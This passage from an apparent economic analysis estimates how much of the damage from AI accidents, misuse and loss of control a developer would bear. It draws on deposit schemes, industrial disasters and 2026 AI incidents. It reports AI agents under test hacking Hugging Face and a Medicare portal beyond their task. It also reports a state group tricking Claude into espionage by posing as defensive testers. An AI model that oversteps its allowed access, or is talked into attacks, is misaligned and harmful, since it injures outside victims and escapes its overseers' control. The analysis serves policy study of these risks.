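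Courts would have to estimate the ratio of accidents to disasters, and experts disagree enormously about it. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, while Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages will seldom be constitutional, and the example with 1,000 accidents already reaches ten. A legislature could change the rule on malice and recklessness, but the constitutional limit would be harder to avoid. Developers might hide their near misses in response, so reporting laws like those in Illinois and New York matter more to the proposal than their small fines suggest.

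### A deposit before deployment

Collecting money from a developer in advance avoids the risk that, after a disaster, the developer is bankrupt or no court can make it pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that, before releasing an advanced system, a developer put a deposit into an account it does not control or into a catastrophe bond. The developer would lose the deposit if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate.

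In Tan's equations, the developer that deploys loses F whenever its system turns out to be unsafe. With p as the chance of a safe system and I as the investment, as before, the payoffs become

leader: pB − (1 − p)(a + F) − I

follower: −(1 − p)a.

The shared loss, a, cancels as before, but F does not, because only the leader pays it. Deploying beats letting the rival deploy when

B > [I + (1 − p)F]/p.

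The two developers together gain only above the joint threshold:

B > [I + 2(1 − p)a]/p.

The two conditions are the same when F = 2a, which Tan calls the "double liability rule". The deposit has to be twice one developer's loss because it must account for the rival's loss and also replace the leader's own loss, which the cancellation removes from the leader's decision.

If nobody will deploy unless this developer does, it compares deploying with a payoff of zero. It then goes ahead when

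B > [I + (1 − p)(a + F)]/p,

and a deposit of a is enough to match the joint condition. Its own loss no longer cancels, so the deposit only has to add the rival's. The table uses the earlier numbers, I = 1, p = 0.8 and a = 20, for which the joint threshold is 11.25.

| Deposit F | Prize above which it deploys if the rival otherwise would | Prize above which it deploys if nobody else would |
|---|---|---|
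| 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 (a) | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 40 (2a) | 11.25 | 16.25 |

At a prize of 8 and a deposit of 20, two developers both wait if they trust each other and both deploy if they don't. Raising the deposit to 40 makes them wait even without trust, but it also stops developers that trust each other from deploying at prizes between 11.25 and 16.25, where they would jointly gain. Tan defends this kind of excess caution for prize-sharing, arguing that the world can recover from a delay but not from ruin.

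The figure of 2a includes only the two developers' losses. If outsiders also lose, the deposit has to equal the total damage, M, when the rival would otherwise deploy, and M − a when nobody would deploy. With M = 200 and a = 20, the deposit is 200 in the first case and 180 in the second.

Tan admits that no company or state could post a deposit of 2a if a is the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for severe disasters that people survive. A smaller deposit still helps, since with these numbers each extra dollar adds 25 cents to the prize needed to set off a race. But a developer might give up even a large deposit if it expected to lose all its power by coming second, so Tan would combine deposits with prize-sharing.

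The required deposit may also be much smaller than 2a. In Tan's text, a developer that deploys without a certificate loses the deposit whether or not a disaster follows, but in the equations it loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe. If the developer is certain to lose the deposit, it needs to equal only the expected damage, 2(1 − p)a, which is 8 in the example instead of 40. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, it would be a hundredth of 2a.

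The smaller deposit is easier to pay, but it only deters developers from deploying without a certificate. A developer could keep the deposit by meeting whatever standard the certifier sets, so a weak standard would leave the race almost as dangerous as before. Tan also argues that certification would reduce the risk of extinction as well as smaller disasters, because the same misalignment causes both. That holds only if the tests can detect the misalignment before release.

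## What a developer loses when its system causes an accident

Laws and insurance policies limit what a company might have to pay after an accident. Accidents in other industries show what companies did pay, and some happened long enough ago that most of the costs are known. An accident here means harm that nobody intended and that people can still stop, as engineers stopped the Deepwater Horizon oil spill by sealing the well.

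A company's payments are only a starting point for estimating its own loss, a, because insurers, taxpayers and customers often cover part of them. The payments are also an imperfect guide to the total damage, M, because fines are punishments rather than measures of harm, and many victims never make a claim.

### Boeing and BP

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and US regulators grounded the model for 20 months. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* puts Boeing's direct costs at $20.7 billion, including $8.6 billion in compensation to airlines and $11.3 billion in extra production and programme costs. A later settlement with the US Justice Department added $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty (Fortune, 2021). Excluding lost sales, Boeing's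 own loss was therefore about $21.4 billion.

The total damage also includes the deaths. Jones's estimate of what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying implies about $10 million per life, or $3.5 billion for the 346 victims. If Boeing's compensation covered everything the airlines lost, the total damage was about $24 billion, and Boeing bore 89 percent of it.

The airlines may have lost more than Boeing paid them. The grounding cost American Airlines alone at least $540 million of income in 2019 (Schlangenstein, 2020, *American Settles With Boeing for Massive Income Hit*). If the airlines lost twice what Boeing paid them, Boeing's share would be 66 percent.

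Lost sales are the most uncertain part of Boeing's losses. The Wikipedia article *Financial impact of the Boeing 737 MAX groundings* gives a bank estimate of over $60 billion, for 1,200 aircraft. That overstates Boeing's loss, because most of a plane's price covers the cost of building it and airlines would have cancelled some orders during the pandemic anyway. Profit that went to Airbus instead was a loss to Boeing but not to the world as a whole, so Boeing's loss could even have been larger than the total damage.

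BP's Deepwater Horizon accident killed 11 workers in April 2010 and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In 2016 BP estimated that the accident would cost it $61.6 billion, or $44 billion after tax deductions (Claims Journal 2016), which left taxpayers to cover the other $17.6 billion. A $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states made up about a third of the pre-tax cost. *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* (U.S. Department of the Interior 2015) describes the settlement as the largest with a single entity in the Justice Department's history.

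The damage to nature is harder to value. The spill killed between 4 and 8.3 billion adult oysters, according to NOAA, the US ocean agency. Economists valued all the damage to natural resources at $17.2 billion by asking households how much they would pay to prevent a similar spill (Kiderra, 2017, *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*). People's answers to such questions may differ from what they would really pay.

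If BP's payments already covered the damage to nature, the total damage was about $61.6 billion and BP bore 71 percent of it. If they covered none of it, the total was $78.8 billion and BP bore 56 percent. BP's share was probably between these two figures, because the settlement with the governments included some money for natural resources.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 did much less damage, but its owner was also much smaller. *Financial and Operational Problems at Three Mile Island*, a 1981 review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, estimated the cleanup cost at about $1.03 billion. Customers had also paid an extra $202 million for replacement electricity. Insurance covered $300 million of the cleanup, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear clean-up to cost $1 billion* (1980).

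If the owner, General Public Utilities, had paid for the rest of the cleanup, it would have borne 59 percent of the total. It couldn't afford to. GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed to Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island* describes the company as "on the brink of insolvency". *Three Mile Island-2*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later upheld a decision to charge the company's customers for the accident. The owner's share of these costs was therefore at most 59 percent.

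The total damage is also in dispute. In *‘Incident’ Costly*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, an opponent of nuclear power, put the cost to consumers and taxpayers at $8 billion or more, including indirect costs. If he was right, the owner bore at most 9 percent of the total.

The 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant did far more damage than its owner, TEPCO, could pay for. In 2016 the Japanese government nearly doubled its estimate of the cost to 21.5 trillion yen, then about $188 billion. TEPCO was to pay 15.9 trillion yen of this, or 74 percent, according to Enerdata, but could pass some of that on to customers through higher prices.

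The state has provided most of the money so far. By 2022 Japan had spent 12.1 trillion yen on the Fukushima disaster, of which 7.1 trillion went to people affected by it (The Asahi Shimbun, *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster*, 2022). The government borrows to cover compensation and decontamination, and the electricity companies repay it from their revenue, which may take more than 40 years according to Associated Press (2022). RNA News gives a later total of 13.5 trillion yen in government bonds, about 8 trillion of which the companies had yet to repay.

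TEPCO's shareholders could lose only the value of their shares, which was about 3.4 trillion yen just before the earthquake, or 16 percent of the official cost of the accident. The state took control of the company in 2012, and much of what TEPCO has paid since then has come from its customers.

The final cost is likely to be higher. TEPCO has since booked a special loss of 903 billion yen for removing melted fuel, and does not expect to start full-scale removal before fiscal 2037, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning*. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private think tank, put the cost at $470 billion to $660 billion, compared with an official figure of $202.5 billion, according to CleanTechnica's *Fukushima’s Final Costs Will Approach A Trillion Dollars Just For Nuclear Disaster*. On that estimate, the shareholders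 bore 5 to 7 percent of the cost.

The table puts the four accidents in order of the share that the company bore.

| Accident | Total damage M | Company's own loss a | Internalized share a/M | Sources | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | $24–33 billion | $21.4 billion | 66–89% | Hartford Business Journal, Fortune | Airlines' unpaid losses, Boeing's lost sales |
| Deepwater Horizon | $62–79 billion | $44 billion | 56–71% | Claims Journal, Kiderra | Value of the damage to nature |
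| Three Mile Island | $1.2–8 billion | At most $0.7 billion | At most 9–59% | GAO, NZPA-Reuter, Nader | Indirect costs |
| Fukushima | 21.5–70 trillion yen | At most 3.4 trillion yen | At most 5–16% | Enerdata, CleanTechnica | Final cost of the cleanup |

BP and Boeing were each worth well over $100 billion before their accidents, so they could pay for them and stay in business. The official cost of Fukushima was six times what TEPCO was worth.

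### What competitors lost

Airbus probably gained from Boeing's accidents, which makes the rival's loss, h, negative. Airlines blamed one aircraft and could buy another.

After the other three accidents, governments treated the problem as industry-wide. The United States stopped new deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months in 2010, so oil companies that had no part in the spill also lost work. After Three Mile Island, Congress considered a bill that would have made other utilities with nuclear licences share the cleanup costs (GAO, *The Cleanup Effort at the TMI Nuclear Generating Station*, 1982).

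In Japan, other power companies bore most of the 5.6 trillion yen that TEPCO did not have to pay, and the state bore the rest. The other companies therefore bore at most 35 percent as much as TEPCO did. They also lost the use of their reactors, since every reactor in Japan had stopped running by May 2012, and this may have cost them more than their contributions did.

Competitors seem to gain from an accident if people blame the company and lose if they blame the technology. Either could happen with AI, because a business that distrusts one company's agents can buy another's, and a government that distrusts AI agents in general will regulate all of them.

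### What the break-in at Hugging Face cost OpenAI

The AI accidents of 2026 were much smaller, and their costs are harder to add up because they are mostly delays and legal trouble. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack lasting about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November.

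After an AI attack, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said only that the talks were going well (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). He wanted the computing power to develop better cyber defences, so the sum doesn't measure what the attack cost his company.

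Delangue also ruled out a lawsuit, partly because a company of about 200 people lacked the means for a long court fight with the biggest AI developers. A large bank would probably have sued, so a developer's expected payment depends partly on whom its system harms.

The attack does not seem to have done Hugging Face lasting harm. In September, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion (Exame, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, 2026). The $100 million would be less than 1 percent of that price.

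California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from conduct the state calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that California is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found.

The penalties could be tiny. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident were one violation, the maximum penalty for 80 of them would be $200,000. The total could be much larger if a court counted each person OpenAI had misled about its safeguards as a separate violation. An order to give up profits might also be expensive, but it is unclear which profits a judge would attribute to unsafe testing.

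California sued OpenAI despite having a financial reason to be lenient. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a private plaintiff also sued in September, asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls that case meritless. Fifteen states have also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

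### The price of a pause

OpenAI probably lost more from delays than from anything it has paid in connection with the break-in. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company stopped more training in September after another incident. Late that month, it shelved the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) also mentions this delay.

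Nobody has published the cost of these delays, but Gan's model allows a rough guess. At the contest strength Gan assumes, a racing lab gains 2.75 percent of its expected earnings by arriving a month earlier. For a company with expected earnings worth $1 trillion, a two-week delay would then cost about $13 billion.

That is probably too high, since OpenAI paused only part of its work. OpenAI also lost less ground because Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and its own riskier training environments for several weeks that same summer.

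A company that learns its agents can escape may stop training partly as a precaution against something worse, which would have been wise even if nobody had been harmed. Only the part of the delay that the company would not have chosen for its own protection counts as a loss from the accident.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have lost sales. In December it agreed to keep its models in the coding tool Grok Build and to offer Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Boeing, by contrast, could not deliver its grounded aircraft.

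The known claims are small beside the companies' revenue. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, after a report of over $40 billion in August. Reuters, citing one source, said Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures are unaudited and project a year's revenue from a shorter recent period. For OpenAI, $100 million is less than a day's revenue on either figure.

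### Costs to other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. A rival's accident therefore created extra work for Anthropic, but the review also uncovered Anthropic's own accidents, which it disclosed on 30 July.

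Mint also reports that a Meta model hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm running the test. If the hacked company had sued, Meta and Irregular could each have blamed the other, which makes it less certain that the developer would pay.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. It plans to demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and from METR, which builds no frontier models. The inquiry therefore burdens OpenAI's rivals too, but OpenAI's accident only partly explains it. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, which made the matter more urgent.

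The clearest example of a shared cost comes from Australia, where in June an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into private files on a government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards.

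After an incident linked to OpenAI, Australia plans to create an AI regulator, make incident reports compulsory and impose heavy penalties on developers that break the rules. The government intends to introduce the law next year, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, so they may not find that part much of a burden. Any burden the rules do impose will fall on OpenAI's rivals as well as on OpenAI.

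On balance, OpenAI's rivals may have lost nothing from its accidents. They face the same inquiries and future rules, but every week that OpenAI paused also gave them time to catch up. For accidents this small, it is more accurate to assume that only the developer bears the risk.

### What share a developer would bear

An internalized share between 30 and 90 percent seems plausible for an accident the developer can afford to pay for. The upper end comes from Boeing. The lower end is roughly half of BP's 56 percent, on the guess that an AI developer would escape payment about half the time.

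That guess is rough, but there are reasons to expect AI developers to pay less often than BP or Boeing. Nobody doubted whose well or aircraft had failed. In the AI accidents so far, a victim won't sue, a developer blames its contractor and a government found no law broken. The industrial accidents are famous partly because they did so much visible damage and had an obvious culprit, so companies may usually pay less than those cases suggest.

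Judging from Fukushima, a company bears less than about 16 percent of the damage when the damage is several times the company's value. That share keeps falling as the damage grows, because bankruptcy caps the company's loss.

A developer may bear a smaller share of the loss in a larger accident than in the incidents of 2026. Suppose the delays cost OpenAI $1 billion and the harm to Hugging Face was $100 million, none of which OpenAI repaid. OpenAI would have borne 91 percent of the total loss. But a two-week pause costs the same however much harm the accident did. If outsiders had lost $10 billion and OpenAI's costs had stayed at $1 billion, its share would have been 9 percent. A larger accident would bring larger lawsuits and probably a longer pause, but these costs might not grow as fast as the harm.

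Small accidents can also go unnoticed and cost the developer nothing. OpenAI didn't detect the Medicare intrusion until August and didn't tell the Australian government until September. If all accidents are the same size, developers or victims discover half of them, and the average developer bears 60 percent of the damage from those, then it bears 30 percent of the damage overall. Compulsory reporting would therefore raise the developer's share even if fines stayed the same.

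Even BP's $44 billion loss would be only 4.4 percent of a trillion-dollar prize. In the invented two-developer race with developer-only risk, a loss of that size raises the safety level only from 0.25 to 0.29.

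## What a developer loses when others misuse its system

If a criminal uses an AI system to hack a hospital, the police will look for the criminal before anyone thinks of the developer. People knew whose product had failed in the industrial accidents and in most of the AI accidents of 2026, but the hospital may know only that somebody got in. Even if it learns which model the attacker used, it has no contract with the developer and must persuade a court to hold the company responsible for someone else's decision.

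A developer probably bears a smaller share of the damage from misuse than from an accident of the same size, because investigators can't always tell whose model was used. Suppose they link half of all attacks to a particular model, and courts hold the developer liable in 40 percent of the linked cases. The developer then pays after 20 percent of attacks. If investigators could always identify the model, the developer would pay after 40 percent.

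The chance is lower still if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what they do with it, close their accounts or recall the copies after the first attack. There may also be no log of which model the attacker used.

### Cyberattacks

Some of the strongest evidence of what an attacker could do with current systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack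 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test was easier than a real attack because the network was small and had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for estimating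 misuse.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Someone using the public versions would have to get around those safeguards, but someone with an open-weight model could remove them. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027.

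The best-documented case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group convinced Anthropic's model Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. These figures come from Anthropic's own investigation.

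Anthropic could connect the operation to Claude because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have been watching. Victims usually can't collect damages from a foreign intelligence service, so a developer that reports such an attack may be the only defendant they can collect from.

AI-assisted attacks have continued, hitting the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department in late 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Neither report names the model used, and its developer loses nothing as long as nobody can identify it.

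### Biological attacks and fraud

A biological attack could do far more damage than most cyberattacks and would be harder to trace to a model, because a pathogen can't be examined for the advice that went into making it. The attacker might have asked a few questions months earlier and done the laboratory work alone. Investigators would have to find the attacker, recover the conversations and show that the answers went beyond what textbooks offer. It is also hard to measure in advance how much a model would help, because an attack depends on practical skill that written tests don't capture.

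Fraud can do modest harm to each victim but a large amount in total. A scam that took $1,000 from each of a million people would do $1 billion of damage, the amount that the Illinois and New York laws treat as catastrophic when one incident causes it. But few victims would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000 from an AI company, or even know that a model had written the messages. They could pool their claims in a joint lawsuit if they could show that the same model was behind them all. Political persuasion is even harder to bring to court, because a voter misled by a chatbot has usually lost nothing that a court can value.

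### Victims who have sued

Most lawsuits over users' crimes concern violence by one person whose conversations with the chatbot have survived. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Many of them concern a single crime.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content, but it did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the shooting say that two employees who reviewed the first account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime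 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

The new complaints in September added a claim that public relations officials had overruled the safety team. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this false. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

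By November there were 41 suits, from families, survivors, the school district and the province. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school. The province says in its complaint that the federal and provincial governments have each committed $100 million to new construction. The deaths add $80 million at about $10 million per life, the figure used earlier for Boeing.

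OpenAI can afford sums of this size, so bankruptcy would not limit what it pays. How much of the damage it pays for depends mostly on whether a court holds it responsible. The province has also asked for punitive damages, which could make OpenAI pay more than the harm cost.

No court had decided that question by early December. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to put most of the shooter's conversations on the public record on 8 December, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports. She was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia on 17 December.

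Other cases had not got much further:

- **Florida State University.** A gunman killed two people there in April 2025, and victims' families and survivors have sued OpenAI. On 25 November 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).
- **Stein-Erik Soelberg.** He killed his mother and himself in Connecticut after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April a federal judge let his estate's suit run alongside a state suit brought for his mother, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The ruling concerned the overlap between the suits and not OpenAI's responsibility.
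- **James Gates.** He says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports, so he may have to prove her plan as well as ChatGPT's part in it.
- **An alleged stalker.** A woman sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. The judge quickly ordered the company to hand over his chat logs and kept his account blocked (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

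The nearest thing to a precedent is a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims against the maker of Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling let the suit continue but did not decide who was at fault. That teenager used the chatbot, whereas the families in Tumbler Ridge have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who may never have used ChatGPT.

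### Who answers for a user's crime

OpenAI says it had no duty to prevent crimes it could not foresee. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, one plaintiff relies on a duty to protect third parties. OpenAI's lawyers argue that this duty does not apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also say that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. In Florida, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

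Negligence law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm because it seems unfair to make people pay for harm they could not have expected. Abungu (2026) explains that AI systems strain this rule, since they may cause harm in ways no human foresaw. Tumbler Ridge is a poor example of that problem because OpenAI's own systems flagged the account for gun violence eight months before the attack. The dispute is mainly about what the company should have done with that warning.

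A developer may not be liable for misuse of its system even if the misuse was foreseeable. The law blog barnoldlaw (2024) points out that courts sometimes refuse to hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime, and that American states already disagree about this for guns. A developer could win in one state and lose in another, and it would bear the cost of defending itself in both.

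OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's conversations and that developers are not responsible when criminals use factual information. A widow suing over the Florida shooting replies that free speech doesn't excuse the company's conduct (Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her argument is stronger when the complaint is about design, such as how ChatGPT responds to signs of danger, than when it is about a fact that anyone could look up.

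Another dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it an online service, which would keep the plaintiffs from bringing strict product liability claims. The EU's new directive covers software, but American courts have not settled the question. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that no US law shields software in general from such claims. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post.

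In a comment thread on Hyperdimensional, one writer proposes limiting or abolishing most of this liability for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. A reader objects that contracts can settle disputes between a developer and its customers, but a stranger injured by a customer has no contract with the developer. Misuse mostly harms strangers, so removing liability would leave many victims able to sue only the criminal.

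The user is the first candidate for legal liability after a cyberattack. In August 2026 a US appeals court found that under federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, accesses a computer. Techdirt notes that the hard part is working out which person. When a customer tells an agent to attack somebody, the customer is the obvious choice. A developer can also argue that the attacker would have got the same help from another model, and this defence gets stronger as open-weight models catch up.

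Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The evidence against OpenAI is strongest in the Tumbler Ridge case because the company was monitoring its users and kept a record of what it found. A developer that had not monitored its users would have no ignored warning to explain. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to monitor as carelessness too, but they could hardly do so for open-weight models, whose use nobody can monitor.

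### An estimate for a very large attack

Suppose misuse of an AI system does $10 trillion of damage, as a deliberately caused pandemic plausibly could. The developer is worth $1 trillion, and there is a 20 percent chance that a court makes it pay. Bankruptcy caps the payment at what the company is worth, so its expected loss is $200 billion, or 2 percent of the damage. All three inputs are guesses, and the table varies them one at a time.

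| Damage | Company's value | Chance of being held liable | Expected own loss a | Internalized share a/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 20% | $20 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 billion | 20% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 billion | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | 20% | $20 billion | 0.2% |
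| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | 20% | $1 trillion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 5% | $50 billion | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% | $1 trillion | 10% |

If the company can pay for all the damage, its expected share of the cost equals its chance of being held liable. If an attack does $10 trillion of damage, the company would bear only 10 percent of the cost even if it were certain to be held liable, because it could pay no more than $1 trillion.

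The chance of liability is probably the weakest input, since no court has found a developer liable in any of the cases above. For an open-weight model, investigators might trace one attack in ten, and courts might hold the developer liable for a fifth of those. The chance of liability would then be 2 percent and the developer's share 0.2 percent.

If the prize for winning the race is $5 trillion, a loss of $200 billion gives a loss-to-prize ratio of 0.04. That is about the same ratio as BP's loss against a trillion-dollar prize, so the $200 billion loss would add just as little safety.

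### What could raise the share

A developer might lose a great deal even if no court holds it liable. Customers could leave if they learned that its model had helped to kill people, and governments could cancel contracts or forbid it to release new models. Both could act without the proof that a court requires.

In the example, suppose investigators trace the attack half the time. When they do, the company loses half its value in customers and contracts, and there is a 40 percent chance that a court takes the other half. On average, the company loses $700 billion when investigators trace the attack and $350 billion overall. With the lost business counted as damage, the company's share of the total rises from 2 to 3.4 percent. For an attack that does $1 trillion of harm, the same assumptions give a share of 28 percent, close to the low end of the estimate for accidents.

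Few governments currently issue AI developers a licence that they could revoke. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues for criminal offences as well, because damages only move money from one party to another. Rules like these could make misuse of a system more expensive for its developer.

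Developers' behaviour suggests they expect some loss from misuse. OpenAI puts safeguards against cyberattacks on the public versions of its models, even though it loses some paying customers as a result. Suppose such safeguards cost a developer $1 billion a year in sales and lower the yearly chance of a huge attack by one percentage point. If the developer thinks that worthwhile, it must expect to lose at least $100 billion from such an attack. Nobody has published real figures for the lost sales or the reduction in risk, and a developer might accept the lost sales out of conscience, which also counts toward its own loss.

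After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to improve how it refers threats to the police and how it detects banned users who return. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* dates the promise to February, two months before the families filed their suits in California. Bad publicity and pressure from Canadian officials may therefore have pushed the company to act before any court did. But OpenAI could make those changes only because it still ran the system, and a company that had published its weights could not have made them.

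## What a developer loses if it loses control of its AI

When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can close the account and the victims can try to sue. Both may be impossible after a loss of control, because the danger comes from the system itself, which may have copied itself onto computers the developer can't reach. In the worst case everyone dies, including the developer's owners and staff.

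### When everyone dies

If an executive expects to live another 40 years and would give up at most five of them to win the race, they would lose eight times as much from extinction as they would gain by winning. The loss-to-prize ratio, a/B, is therefore 8. The internalized share, a/M, is one life in about 8 billion. The executive would have the same reason to be careful if the disaster killed only the people in the company's offices.

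Extinction would also kill executives at rival companies, so h equals a. This makes it the closest real case to the models of shared risk. In the hypothetical two-developer race, a shared loss gives a safety level of (1 + a/B)/4, capped at 1, so two executives like this one would both take every precaution.

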